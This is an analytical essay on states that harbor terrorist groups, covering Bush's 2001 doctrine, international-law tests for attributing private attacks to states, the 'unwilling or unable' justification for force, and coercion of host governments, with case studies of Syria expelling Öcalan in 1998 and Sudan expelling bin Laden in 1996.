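Bush's sentence of 11 September put hosts on the same level as terrorists. It also used a single verb for all hosts, so it did not distinguish among them. A government that built camps for a group and one that ignored the group's fundraisers could both be said to harbor it. In October 2001 Bush spoke of a war against governments that "support or shelter" terrorists, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript. The next month he told the United Nations that the allies of terror were "equally guilty of murder," PBS (2001) reported.

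American law later also treated some inaction as support for terrorism. The provision Reeves quotes covers a government that "with knowledge, allows, tolerates, or disregards" terrorists' use of its territory as a sanctuary. Unlike Bush's sentence, it requires knowledge.

The best argument for treating all degrees of complicity alike is that governments exploit the differences between them. Deniability is one of the main reasons states work through terrorist groups. Byman observes that states often give a group enough help to strengthen it but not enough to justify serious retaliation. Some leave the work to others, as Pakistan did when it let an allied religious party support the Taliban. When challenged, governments deny everything, call the group a resistance movement, plead weakness or point to the terrorists they have arrested. If only arms shipments counted as sponsorship, a careful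 government would stop just short of them. A rule that treats helping and allowing alike makes this harder. It also requires less proof, which is useful because foreign intelligence services find it hard to document what a government has not done.

The objection to equal treatment is that it punishes different conduct the same way. Canada's tolerance of Tamil fundraisers would deserve the same response as Libya's missiles. A government that faces the same penalty for tolerating a group as for arming it also gains nothing by ending the arms shipments unless it can expel the group as well, which may be politically impossible. Byman makes this complaint about the US state sponsors list, and Syria's behavior supports him. Syria was fighting jihadists, but it got no credit from Washington because it still backed groups that attacked Israel. It then let jihadists cross its territory to fight American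 forces in Iraq.

In Lawfare, Byman recommends coercion for active sponsors, a mix of persuasion and penalties for passive ones, and money and technical help for governments that lack capacity. Bombing a passive sponsor would probably turn its public further against cooperation. Force can backfire even against active sponsors. Qaddafi greatly expanded his help to the IRA after Britain supported the American air strikes on Libya in 1986.

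Byman partly accepts the argument from deniability. He wants governments to treat deliberate inaction as a form of sponsorship, but with penalties that rise and fall with a host's conduct. This combination is stronger than the 2001 wording because it denies passive sponsors their excuse and still rewards partial progress. Its weakness is that someone must judge each host's motives and abilities, which the host will usually know better than its accusers do.

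### Cases on the border

A divided government may fight a group and help it at the same time. In 2006, 23 jihadists escaped from a prison in Yemen, including several who had played leading roles in the attack on the USS Cole. Members of Yemen's main counterterrorism service apparently helped them, yet the government later recaptured or killed some of the fugitives. There are similar doubts about Pakistan's military intelligence service. William Milam, a former US ambassador, said the president firmly controlled it, and other officials noted that its reputation as a rogue agency helped the government keep Western goodwill. How leaders respond to such help is probably the best guide to the state's complicity. A state looks weak or badly run if its leaders punish the officials involved, but it looks like a passive sponsor if they promote those officials or deliberately avoid asking what happened.

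The Saudi rulers had reason to fear a public backlash if they acted against al-Qaeda, because they depended on the clergy for their legitimacy and many Saudis saw the causes al-Qaeda championed as just. Byman still counts the kingdom as a passive sponsor, because it had a choice, even if an unpleasant one. The monarchy survived the crackdown it began after al-Qaeda attacked Riyadh in May 2003, which suggests that it could have acted sooner. But the attacks also turned leading clerics against the militants, so a crackdown was less dangerous in 2003 than it would have been in 2000. In other cases, a government is unable to act, not just afraid to. Lebanon's government could suppress Fatah al-Islam, a jihadist group with little popular support, but it could not have disarmed Hezbollah even if it had wanted to.

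The hardest governments to classify are those that never built the capacity to act. Pakistan governed its tribal areas through local notables, as the British had, so it had little power of its own there. Turkey could have policed its border with Syria better during the Syrian civil war, but it cared more about overthrowing President Bashar al-Assad. Byman would judge such governments by their effort rather than their present strength. That standard suits Turkey, whose motive was plain. It is harsher on Greece, which had a respectable reason to keep its police weak, and on the United States, where free-speech law protected some of the IRA's fundraising.

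Every government neglects some capacity, so a test of whether a state "could have built it" may cover almost any state. Byman went further in a talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *Turning a Blind Eye*, arguing that governments should bear the burden of knowing what happens on their territory. A duty to know would address willful ignorance, but it would also cover governments that were merely inattentive. A narrower rule could hold a host responsible only after another state had given it specific evidence and a reasonable time to respond. After that, the host could no longer claim it had seen no need to build the capacity.

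## When a private group's attack counts as a state's act in law

International law has no scale of complicity like Byman's. A state is generally not responsible for what private people do, even on its own soil, unless their acts can be attributed to it, meaning that the law treats them as acts of the state. If they can't be, the host may still have broken the law through its own conduct, for instance by ignoring a duty to stop the group, but it is then responsible only for that conduct.

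Whether a host has broken the law and whether another state may use force on its territory are separate questions, though much of the argument over Afghanistan treats them as one. The UN Charter of 1945 bans force between states, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" against a member. A host can break the law without giving other states the right to invade, and some lawyers think that even a blameless host may have to tolerate foreign air strikes.

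### The tests before 2001

On 4 November 1979, Iranian militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The assault lasted about three hours, and no police or soldiers intervened. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice held that the assault was not Iran's act. It would have been only if a state organ had instructed the militants to carry out that specific operation. Ayatollah Khomeini had urged students a few days earlier to step up their attacks on the United States, and he reportedly telephoned his congratulations that evening, but the judges did not think either amounted to an order.

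The judges did hold Iran responsible for failing to act. Treaties obliged it to protect embassies, and the judges found that the authorities knew their duty, knew from the embassy's calls for help that they had to act, had the means to do so and still failed completely. The evidence that they had the means was strong. Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the same embassy from an earlier attack in February 1979, and two days after the November assault the authorities got militants out of an Iraqi consulate. Iran's inaction is close to what Byman calls passive sponsorship.

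Khomeini and other Iranian officials then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. The judges held, in a passage quoted in *The War in Afghanistan* (Terry 2011), that this made the militants agents of Iran and the continued detention of the hostages Iran's own act. A state can therefore make a private act its own after the fact, but in this case the government had prolonged the occupation as well as approved it.

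The strict test comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels who fought Nicaragua's left-wing government in the 1980s. The ICJ (1986) found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the main contra force, and that the contras had planned some operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. Nicaragua wanted the court to treat the contras' killings and kidnappings as American acts. The court considered whether the contras depended so completely on the United States that they were in effect an arm of its government. It found too little evidence of this, partly because the contras had kept fighting after American military aid stopped in October 1984. Nicaragua therefore had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. Money, weapons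 and even help in choosing targets were not enough, since the contras could have committed the crimes without American control. The court held the United States responsible only for its own conduct, much of which it condemned.

The same judgment also defined the kind of armed attack that gives a state the right to self-defense. According to the passage Terry quotes, a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands to carry out sufficiently grave violence abroad or is substantially involved in that violence. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support may be illegal, but it is not an armed attack, so the victim state has a legal complaint but no right to go to war over it.

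In 1999, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The tribunal had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on how closely the Bosnian Serb forces were tied to the government in Belgrade. It rejected effective control as too strict and held that a state needs only "overall control" of an organized group, without having to order each act. But Jinks (2003), in *State Responsibility for the Acts of Private Armed Groups*, points out that both tests require the state to direct or control the group, so supporting or encouraging it is not enough.

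In August 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its Articles on State Responsibility, which lawyers widely treat as a statement of existing law. Under Article 8, private conduct counts as the state's if the people involved were acting on its instructions or "under the direction or control of" the state. Dinstein reads the commission's commentary as supporting the effective control test in *Terrorism and Afghanistan*, although the commission accepted that the degree of control could vary with the facts. Article 11 turns the later part of the Tehran ruling into a general rule, so that a state becomes responsible for conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

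Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another state break the law is also responsible. As Jinks notes, the Articles have no matching rule for a state that helps a private group. Eatwell (2019), in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, argues that sponsors can therefore avoid direct responsibility by keeping their proxies at arm's length. She proposes a separate rule on complicity rather than a looser control test. Under that rule, the sponsor would be responsible for encouraging or facilitating the group's crimes.

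### One sheltered group under each test

Suppose a government lets a foreign militant group live and train in its mountains. The government knows that the group plans attacks abroad, and it has refused written requests to close the camps. The group then bombs a port in another country and kills 400 people. The government did not choose the target, pay for the bomb or know the date.

The bombing is not the government's act under the effective control test, because the government did not direct the operation. It is not the government's act under the overall control test either, because giving a group a place to live does not amount to running it. The government also has not adopted the bombing, and a speech praising the bombers would probably not change that, because adopting an act takes more than approving of it.

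But the government has broken a duty of its own. Dinstein cites the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The government is responsible for leaving the camps open, but not for the bombing itself. The table changes the facts a little at a time and shows whether the bombing becomes the government's act.

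| What the government does | Effective control | Overall control | Adoption | Has it broken its own duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly shelters the group | No | No | No | Yes |
| Also pays, arms and trains it | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Also helps plan the group's campaign in general | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Orders the bombing | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Only shelters the group, but later claims the bombing as its own | No | No | Yes | Yes |

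On the available evidence, the Taliban belong in the first row. Terry quotes a Congressional Research Service report of 13 September 2001, which found that neither bin Laden nor the Taliban appeared to be acting on the other's behalf.

### What the United States claimed in October 2001

The United States made its legal case in a one-page letter to the Security Council, *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2001). John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the UN, wrote that the United States was acting in self-defense. He said that al-Qaeda, "supported by the Taliban regime," had played a central role in the September 11 attacks, and that the Taliban had made the attacks and the continuing threat possible by letting al-Qaeda use their territory as a base. He did not allege that the Taliban had ordered the attacks, helped plan them or known of them.

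Negroponte did not say which legal theory he relied on. He could have meant that the Taliban were responsible for the attacks, or that the United States had to use force on their soil to reach al-Qaeda. But he listed the Taliban's military installations as targets along with al-Qaeda's camps, which is hard to explain if al-Qaeda was the only enemy. In its letter of the same day, which Terry quotes, Britain also described the action as directed against both.

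The Security Council had already recognized the right of self-defense in Resolution 1368, on 12 September, and reaffirmed it in *Resolution 1373* (2001), on 28 September. The reaffirmation was only in the preamble, but Resolution 1373 also ordered all states to deny terrorists safe haven and give them no support, "active or passive." That order was binding, so passive sponsorship of terrorists now clearly broke international law.

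Neither resolution mentions Afghanistan. The Council called the attacks a threat to international peace and security and avoided the words "armed attack," which it had used in 1990 when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Terry takes this as a sign of hesitation. Jinks concedes the ambiguity but thinks the Council must have seen the events as at least arguably an armed attack, since it had no other reason to bring up self-defense. Neither Washington nor London claimed the Council had authorized the war, and a state acting in self-defense does not need authorization.

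The war had very broad support among other states. On 12 September NATO invoked its mutual defense clause for the first time, on condition that the attack had come from abroad, and confirmed the decision on 2 October. The Organization of American States took a similar step. More than 40 countries, including Russia, China and India, offered some form of help, according to Ozubide's *How the Use of Force Against Non-State Actors Transformed the Law* (2016). Canada reported its own measures to the Security Council (United Nations, *Letter dated 24 October 2001 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*, 2001). Iran and Iraq called the war illegal, but Stahn's *International Law at a Crossroads* (2002) found "little or no international opposition" overall.

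The support had limits. On 8 October, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said that the states concerned had set their military action in the context of the Council's words on self-defense, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US government service. He was describing their claim, without endorsing it. Governments that accepted a war against one host were also uneasy about a general license to attack hosts. Negroponte had written that self-defense might require "further actions with respect to other organizations and other States," and Dawn reported Annan's comment that this line "disturbed some of us."

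### Did the threshold for attribution fall?

Jinks, an American law professor, thinks the response to the 9/11 attacks may have lowered the threshold for attributing a private group's attack to a state from control to "harboring or supporting." The United States never tried to show that al-Qaeda acted on the Taliban's behalf, yet the Security Council, NATO and the Organization of American States supported it. In November 2001 the Council condemned the Taliban for letting al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base and for giving bin Laden safe haven. If self-defense requires an attack by a state, and other governments accepted the war in Afghanistan as self-defense, they must have treated harboring as enough to make the attack Afghanistan's act.

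The argument depends on the premise that governments that accepted the war still believed self-defense requires an attack by a state. They may have stopped believing this, and many may not have had any legal theory.

Jinks does not welcome the change he describes. Rules of attribution apply across international law, so a rule written for al-Qaeda's hosts would also apply to the United States and its partners. The United States would be responsible for atrocities by the Northern Alliance, which it had armed. Al-Qaeda's acts would arguably also count as acts of Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Sudan and the Philippines. Captured terrorists would have a better claim to be prisoners of war, and their groups might claim a state's immunity from lawsuits. Jinks would rather define what host states must do about terrorists and penalize those that fail to do it. These are good reasons to oppose the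 rule, but they do not show whether governments adopted it.

Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, reaches a similar result by another route. Relying on the Tehran case, he argues that the Taliban "assumed responsibility" for the attack by offering al-Qaeda a haven in defiance of their legal duties and of binding Security Council resolutions. But the judges in that case at first held Iran responsible only for failing to act, and they treated the militants as Iran's agents only once its leaders had approved and prolonged the embassy occupation. The Taliban never endorsed the attacks of 11 September, and Terry notes that some Taliban representatives condemned them. The ruling therefore supports the claim that the Taliban broke their own duties, but not the claim that the attack was legally their act.

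### Does self-defense reach the group itself?

On another view, a state may defend itself against whoever attacks it, so attribution no longer matters. Dinstein, who also makes the argument about the Taliban, has held this view since before 2001. The Charter's ban on force applies to states, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack against a member without specifying who must carry it out. Supporters also cite the Caroline incident of 1837, when British troops burned a ship held by Canadian rebels in American waters. The two governments argued over whether this was self-defense, but apparently neither thought it mattered that the rebels were not a state.

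Ozubide adds that states now use force against groups without blaming the host, citing the United States against al-Qaeda and Turkey against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Neither example is very good, because Negroponte's letter did blame the Taliban and, according to Terry, Turkey gave no legal justification for its incursions into Iraq in 2007 and 2008.

Terry answers the textual argument with history. He says the drafters saw no need to name the attacker in 1945 because they assumed it would be a state. Staff of the US Senate's foreign relations committee wrote a few years later that Article 51 "clearly contemplates" an attack by one state on another. In 1974 the UN General Assembly defined aggression to include the acts of armed bands only where a state had sent them or was substantially involved. The Caroline correspondence is older than the Charter, and governments at the time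 did not have to show an armed attack. This history is convincing about what most states believed before 2001, but they could have changed their minds afterward.

The view can justify bombing al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, but justifying the overthrow of the Taliban government requires further argument.

### Was Afghanistan an exception?

Terry believes the war was illegal and that other states' tolerance of it did not change the law. His best evidence is how governments behaved later. When Russia bombed Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002, the United States protested, although it agreed that the fighters were terrorists and that Georgia had not dealt with them. The Security Council condemned the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 without mentioning self-defense. The Council's response is weaker evidence than the US protest, because most of the bombers had been living in Spain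 and Britain and there was no obvious foreign host to attack.

Another view is that the war was lawful but its facts were too unusual to support a general rule. Stahn thinks governments turned from criminal justice to force because of the scale of the attacks. The Taliban had also defied the Security Council's orders to give up bin Laden, and few host states have a similar record. This narrower view best fits how governments reacted in October 2001, when they supported the war on the Taliban but worried about the sentence on "other States."

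### What the court ruled afterward

The International Court of Justice returned to these questions three times in the next six years. In its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, the court described self-defense as a response to an "armed attack by one State against another State" and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks on it to any foreign state. But the setting was unusual because the attacks came from territory that Israel controlled, and the court distinguished the case from Resolutions 1368 and 1373 on that basis. Three judges, Rosalyn Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal, objected to limiting self-defense to attacks by states.

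In 2005 the court ruled on Uganda's military campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Uganda had defended as a response to raids by rebels based there. The judges found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved, so they did not attribute the raids to it, and they rejected Uganda's plea of self-defense. But they said they did not need to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Terry gives more weight to the rejection of Uganda's plea than to the question the court left open. Kooijmans and Bruno Simma wrote separately that an attacked state should keep its right of self-defense even if the attacker is not a state. The judgment is some evidence against that view but does not rule it out.

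The Bosnian Genocide case of 2007 is the strongest authority against the idea that harboring is now enough for attribution. Bosnia wanted the court to hold Serbia responsible for the massacre at Srebrenica. The judges reaffirmed effective control and rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, because it stretched the connection between a state and the conduct it answers for "almost to breaking point." Harboring is an even looser connection, so it would surely fail too, unless terrorism had a special rule, which the judges had no reason to consider. They still held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide. Serbia was therefore responsible for its own failure to act, as Iran was in 1980, but not for the killing.

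Dinstein accuses the International Court of Justice of "serious blunders" whenever it has dealt with self-defense. The court's rulings bind only the parties, and governments can change customary law by what they do and accept. But a state that claims the law has changed has to show that other states agree, and the court's rulings offer little support for that claim.

### The unwilling or unable claim

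Suppose a host state neither controls a group nor endorses its attacks, but does not stop them and will not let foreign troops in. Under the court's approach, the victim state may have no lawful way to use force. Dinstein would let the victim do what the host should have done, which he calls "extra-territorial law enforcement," if there has been an armed attack and the host has failed to deal with the group. The victim may use force only against the group. His example is Turkey's operations against the PKK in northern Iraq. No one accused Iraq's government of complicity, and in his view Turkey was not at war with Iraq.

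Governments now usually argue that the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. They use this claim to justify force, but it does not make the host responsible for the group's attack. An unwilling host has usually also broken its duty. A host that is truly unable may have done nothing wrong but still faces the same strikes.

The United States made the claim formally in September 2014, in a letter to the Security Council about its strikes against the Islamic State group in Syria, which Syria's government had not invited. Australia, Canada and Turkey used similar language in 2015. Germany and Belgium relied more cautiously on the Syrian government's loss of control over the territory. Syria rejected the claim. Mexico and Brazil have objected to it on principle, and in February 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting of Security Council members on the limits of self-defense. The Non-Aligned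 Movement, a bloc of about 120 states, has long opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51. In 2026 governments were still divided. The claim has fairly few open supporters, but they include some of the states most able to act on it, and many governments have never stated a position.

One objection is that the attacking state decides for itself whether the host has failed. Terry warns that a right to strike groups wherever they are could turn a terrorist attack into a war with a country that has done nothing wrong, and he suggests imagining India and Pakistan using the rule. Supporters reply that a state under attack cannot wait indefinitely for a neighbor that does nothing. But governments usually state the claim without specifying how long the victim must wait or what evidence it must first show the host.

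Even its supporters accept that the force must be necessary and proportionate. In the case against Uganda, the court remarked that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from the border would not seem proportionate to cross-border raids. By that standard, a host's failure to act could justify striking a camp but hardly removing the host's government. To justify overthrowing the Taliban, the United States needed to show either that the Taliban were responsible for the attack or that it could not stop al-Qaeda while the Taliban held power. Negroponte came closer to the second argument when he blamed the continuing threat on the Taliban's refusal to change their policy.

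## Forcing a government to act against a group on its soil

A state under attack from a group abroad can go after the group itself, which the "unwilling or unable" claim would permit. It can also threaten or strike the host until the host deals with the group. In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), the political scientists Pearlman and Atzili named this second approach for its three parties: the coercing state, the host and the group. Bush's ultimatum to the Taliban was an attempt at triadic coercion, at least until he approved a plan to overthrow them.

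Israel has used triadic coercion against every state on its borders since 1949. Pearlman and Atzili studied seventy years of these cases and concluded that the method works only on hosts with strong regimes, however powerful the coercing state is. Weaker targets are usually expected to give in sooner, because an ordinary military threat demands something the target can do by itself, such as withdrawing its troops. A host has to confront an armed group that may have thousands of fighters and a sympathetic public, and bombing the government does not improve its ability to do that, though it may make it more willing to try.

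Pearlman and Atzili call a regime strong if it has cohesion and capacity, whatever the size of its army. A cohesive government can decide that avoiding foreign strikes matters more than the group's cause, and can keep to that decision when it is unpopular. A capable government has the police, intelligence and authority to enforce the decision. If a government lacks either cohesion or capacity, the strikes hurt the host without reducing the group's attacks.

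Coercion requires a host regime strong enough to act against the group, but a strong regime can still refuse, as the Taliban did. Strong regimes often have little reason to refuse, however. The book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2018) says that Arab governments' dealings with armed groups depended less on ideology than on concern for their own survival. A ruler who shelters a group because it is useful may drop it once it becomes dangerous to him.

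### Egypt, Syria and Lebanon

Egypt is the clearest of Pearlman and Atzili's cases because its regime changed while the border and the coercing state stayed the same. After 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, sometimes to attack soldiers or civilians, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. Pearlman and Atzili argue that both King Farouk and the officers who overthrew him in 1952 wanted to prevent the raids but didn't have enough police or authority in the Gaza Strip to do it. After the Suez War of 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser was far stronger at home, and he had seen what Israel's army could do. Egypt then took effective steps to stop attacks from its territory.

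The war therefore increased both the regime's strength and its fear of Israel, as Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. UN peacekeepers also patrolled the Gaza border from 1957 to 1967. Before the war, Egypt had not always tried to prevent raids. In 1955, after a large Israeli attack on Gaza, it began organizing its own, so Israeli pressure may at first have made the problem worse.

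*Israel's Next War with Hezbollah* (Atzili, 2018) calls Israel's retaliation against Syria in the 1960s, when Syria went through several coups, futile. Israeli threats worked in the 1970s, after Hafez al-Assad had established a stable dictatorship. But Assad kept only his own border quiet. He went on backing groups that fought Israel from Lebanon, where other people bore most of the retaliation.

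Lebanon is the standard example of a host government too weak to coerce the group on its soil. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) counts Israel's attempts in the 1990s to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah as failures, and contrasts them with Nazi Germany's success in 1938 in maneuvering Britain and France into coercing Czechoslovakia. The article treats the intermediary's leverage over the final target as essential to the method. Britain and France had a great deal of leverage over Czechoslovakia, whose security depended on them, while the Lebanese government had very little over Hezbollah.

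The finding about regime strength would be circular if a scholar called a regime strong because it controlled the armed groups on its soil. Pearlman and Atzili reduce this risk by judging regimes on their origins, composition, institutions and ties to society. But they made those judgments knowing how each case had turned out, and most of their evidence comes from a single coercing state. The cases give stronger support to the claim that very weak hosts cannot act against armed groups than to any exact threshold of strength.

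Pearlman and Atzili began their research after Israel bombed Lebanon in 2006, asking why states keep pressuring weak hosts if the pressure fails. Their explanation is strategic culture, the beliefs and habits of a country's security establishment. In Atzili's account, Israel used triadic coercion, or pressure on a host to stop a group, by trial and error in its early decades, but from the mid-1990s its commanders came to assume that any show of force would deter. They also thought it just to punish a host that ought to stop a group, even if it couldn't. The harboring doctrine is open to the same confusion, because "no distinction" can mean that hosts deserve punishment or that punishment will make them act. A policy may punish hosts that deserve it without getting them to act against the group.

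### A simple model of the host's choice

A strong host still has to decide whether to comply. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the coercing state will punish the host if it refuses.
- q is the chance that the coercing state will punish it even if it complies.
- L is the loss the host would suffer from punishment.
- V is the group's value to the host, for instance as a weapon against a rival.
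- D is the domestic cost of acting against the group, such as riots or a split in the army.

A host that refuses keeps V but expects to lose p × L. A host that complies gives up V, pays D and still expects to lose q × L. It does better by complying when

(p − q) × L > V + D.

The left side is the expected punishment the host avoids by complying, and the right side is what it loses by complying. V + D is 30 throughout the table.

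| Situation | p | q | L | (p − q) × L | Host's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good assurance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | Complies |
| Poor assurance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | Refuses |
| Poor assurance, harsher punishment | 0.5 | 0.3 | 200 | 40 | Complies |
| Certain punishment either way | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | Refuses |

The first two rows differ only in how confident the host is that complying will save it. With p at 0.5 and L at 100, the host complies only if q is below 0.2. A harsher threat can make up for a poor assurance, as the third row shows, but no threat will work if the host expects the same punishment whether or not it complies. Preparing for war can raise both p and q, because an army that is ready to overthrow a government looks as if it might do so even if the government complies.

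Regime strength affects D, since a fragile government may fall if it turns on a popular group. It also affects q. Suppose the host has a chance s of succeeding against the group, and the coercing state punishes failure as it would punish refusal. Trying then reduces the expected punishment by only s × (p − q) × L. In the first row of the table, that is 40 × s, so the host will try only if s is above 0.75. A government with an even chance of success would do better to leave the group alone, even if it believed every assurance.

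In the model, the host is a single decision-maker. In a divided government, the ministers who benefit from the group may not be the ones whose ministries get bombed, so there is no single V or D. Also, the relevant p and q are the host's beliefs, which a bluff can change.

### Turkey and Syria in October 1998

For years, Syria sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the PKK, in Damascus. The PKK had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984, and by the Turkish government's count the war had killed more than 35,000 people by late 1997. Turkey controls the sources of the Euphrates and was building dams on it. According to the Washington Institute, an American research organization, Syria supported the PKK mainly to press Turkey to let more water through. Syria denied that Öcalan was in the country. In 1987, 1992 and 1993 it signed promises to stop supporting the group, and each time its support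 fell and then recovered. According to Tonkuş's *Turkish-Syrian Crisis of 1998 and Its Aftermath*, Turkey sent another demand in January 1996, and Syria did not answer.

Turkey made a much more insistent threat in the fall of 1998. On 16 September General Atilla Ateş, the commander of its land forces, spoke near the border and called on Syria to expel Öcalan and the PKK. *Turkish-Syrian Relations* (Tür 2010) recounts that Turkey's National Security Council approved a plan of action on 30 September and that 10,000 more troops went to the border. The next day the chief of the general staff spoke of an "undeclared state of war," and President Süleyman Demirel told parliament that Turkey was running out of patience. The press reported the troop movements widely, but the Washington Institute noted that they were unconfirmed.

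Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, traveled between the two capitals to mediate. He reported that Demirel wanted Syria to take a step that would help him persuade the Turkish army to back down. Assad refused to issue a statement condemning the PKK, but on 6 October his vice president, Abdul Halim Khaddam, met Öcalan and pressed him to leave. Öcalan flew to Greece two days later. On 20 October, Turkish and Syrian officials signed an agreement in Adana, Turkey. In the agreement, Syria outlawed the PKK, barred Öcalan from returning and promised to deny the group camps, weapons, money and transit. The two governments also set up a direct telephone line between their security officials. Syria did not promise to extradite anyone, and it agreed only to consider Turkey's proposal for a system to check compliance.

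Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan's high-profile exit from Syria* prints minutes of the 6 October meeting and extracts from Khaddam's papers, which show how Syria weighed its choice. Khaddam feared for the oil and wheat areas in the northeast. He told Öcalan that a Turkish attack on the oil installations would paralyze Syria and that an attack on the farms would leave people hungry. Syria had no troops on that border because its army faced Israel. L was therefore very large. V was modest, since Khaddam saw no sense in risking war for a cause that was not Syria's own. D was also small, because a dictatorship could send away a foreign guest whose presence it had never admitted. Khaddam broke with the regime in 2005, and his account of his grief at the meeting may be self-serving, but this reasoning fits what Syria did.

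Turkey also kept q low. Al-Monitor's *Five Lessons From Turkey's 1998 Standoff With Syria* (2013) argues that Turkey left Assad a graceful way out and a chance of normal relations. Turkey asked Syria to extradite Öcalan but accepted his expulsion, which was much less humiliating. Its ambassador told the Syrians to hand Öcalan over or expel him, and said, "Turkey will take it from there."

The Syrians doubted that Turkey wanted only Öcalan. Khaddam told Öcalan that the PKK was a pretext and that Turkey, Israel and the United States meant to bring down the Syrian government. Öcalan agreed, but argued that only his fighters were holding Turkey back, so giving him up would encourage it to attack. In the model's terms, he was claiming that q was higher than p. Khaddam concluded instead that removing the pretext would make Arab and other governments more willing to restrain Turkey. He may have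 exaggerated the plot to win Öcalan over, but his argument is sound. A host that distrusts the coercing state can still lower q by complying, if compliance brings it the support of other countries.

It is less clear that Turkey would have attacked. Roberts (1999), in *Turkey Looking Southeast*, called the episode "a phoney crisis" in strictly military terms, because a build-up of only 10,000 troops suggested the Turkish high command did not expect a war. Even if Roberts was right, Assad had to act on what he could know at the time. His head of political security told Öcalan that they had no idea whether the enemy would strike "today or tomorrow."

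### Threat or general weakness

Tür puts Syria's retreat in the context of its long decline. The collapse of the Soviet Union had cut off its supply of modern weapons, and Turkey's growing military cooperation with Israel raised the prospect of a war on two fronts. By the Washington Institute's figures, Syria had about 40 modern combat aircraft while Turkey had some 200 F-16s, and Turkey's ground forces were twice the size of Syria's. Tür cites the political scientist Fred Lawson, who attributes Syria's friendlier policy to several developments that together made armed conflict with Turkey much more damaging. On this view, the troops on the border only brought forward a retreat that Syria would have had to make anyway. Assad's son and successor, Bashar, went further in 2009 and said that Syria had acted "not out of fear" but because it preferred Turkey's friendship to that of the Kurds. Tür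 thinks any such preference arose from necessity.

Syria's general weakness does not explain why it gave way when it did. It had lost its Soviet patron by the end of 1991, yet it broke the promises it made in 1992 and 1993 and ignored the demand of January 1996. It gave way within weeks once Turkey threatened war openly and repeatedly. Syria's weakness made L large and the threat raised p, and neither would have been enough alone.

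The case for general weakness is stronger for what happened afterward. In early 1999 the Washington Institute doubted that the agreement would last, and pointed out that the Syrian official who signed it had also signed the failed protocol of 1993. But Syria kept to it for more than a decade, and once the crisis had passed it had other reasons to cooperate. Trade with Turkey grew, and after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 both governments feared that an independent Kurdish state would emerge there.

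*The End of Pax Adana* (Cagaptay and Evans 2012) describes how the arrangement collapsed after the Arab uprisings of 2011. Turkey backed the rebels fighting Bashar al-Assad, and his government supported the Syrian wing of the PKK. A possible explanation under the model is that once Turkey was trying to overthrow Assad whatever he did about the Kurds, q was about as high as p, so he gained nothing by keeping his father's promise.

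### Sudan and bin Laden in 1996

Sudan, where bin Laden lived from 1991, faced sanctions and isolation rather than a threat of invasion, so it is only loosely a case of triadic coercion. In June 1995 Egyptian militants tried to kill Mubarak in Ethiopia. Sudan had sheltered them and did not hand over three suspects. In April 1996 the UN Security Council ordered other states to reduce Sudan's diplomatic missions and restrict visits by its officials. These measures took effect on 10 May, and bin Laden left for Afghanistan nine days later.

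The sequence makes the sanctions look more effective than they were. The resolution did not mention bin Laden, and Sudan never surrendered the three suspects it demanded. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sudan had already begun asking the United States and other governments in February what would ease the pressure, and it offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him. The Saudis, who had revoked his citizenship, refused. Egypt and Libya were also pressing Sudan about the militants it sheltered.

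Bin Laden had become less valuable to his hosts as well. His companies were running out of money, and President Omar al-Bashir's supporters were displacing those of Hassan al-Turabi, the Islamist leader who had welcomed him. Bin Laden had few Sudanese followers who would protest if he left. With V and D both low, mild pressure could be enough. He may also have wanted to leave, since he had survived at least one assassination attempt in Sudan.

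Sudan gained little by expelling bin Laden. The United States imposed a trade embargo in 1997 and destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with missiles in August 1998, and the UN sanctions stayed in place until September 2001. Washington had other complaints, including Sudan's civil war and its ties to other militant groups, so it never promised that expelling him would settle everything. But another government could reasonably conclude from the case that q was high.

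### When the danger moves

Bin Laden's departure was a success for American policy toward Sudan, but it moved al-Qaeda to a worse place. This is an example of displacement, in which one host complies and the group takes its people and plans to another. The 9/11 Commission found that bin Laden left Sudan significantly weakened. He landed in Jalalabad, which the Taliban captured that September, and rebuilt his organization under hosts who cared much less about foreign pressure than the Sudanese had.

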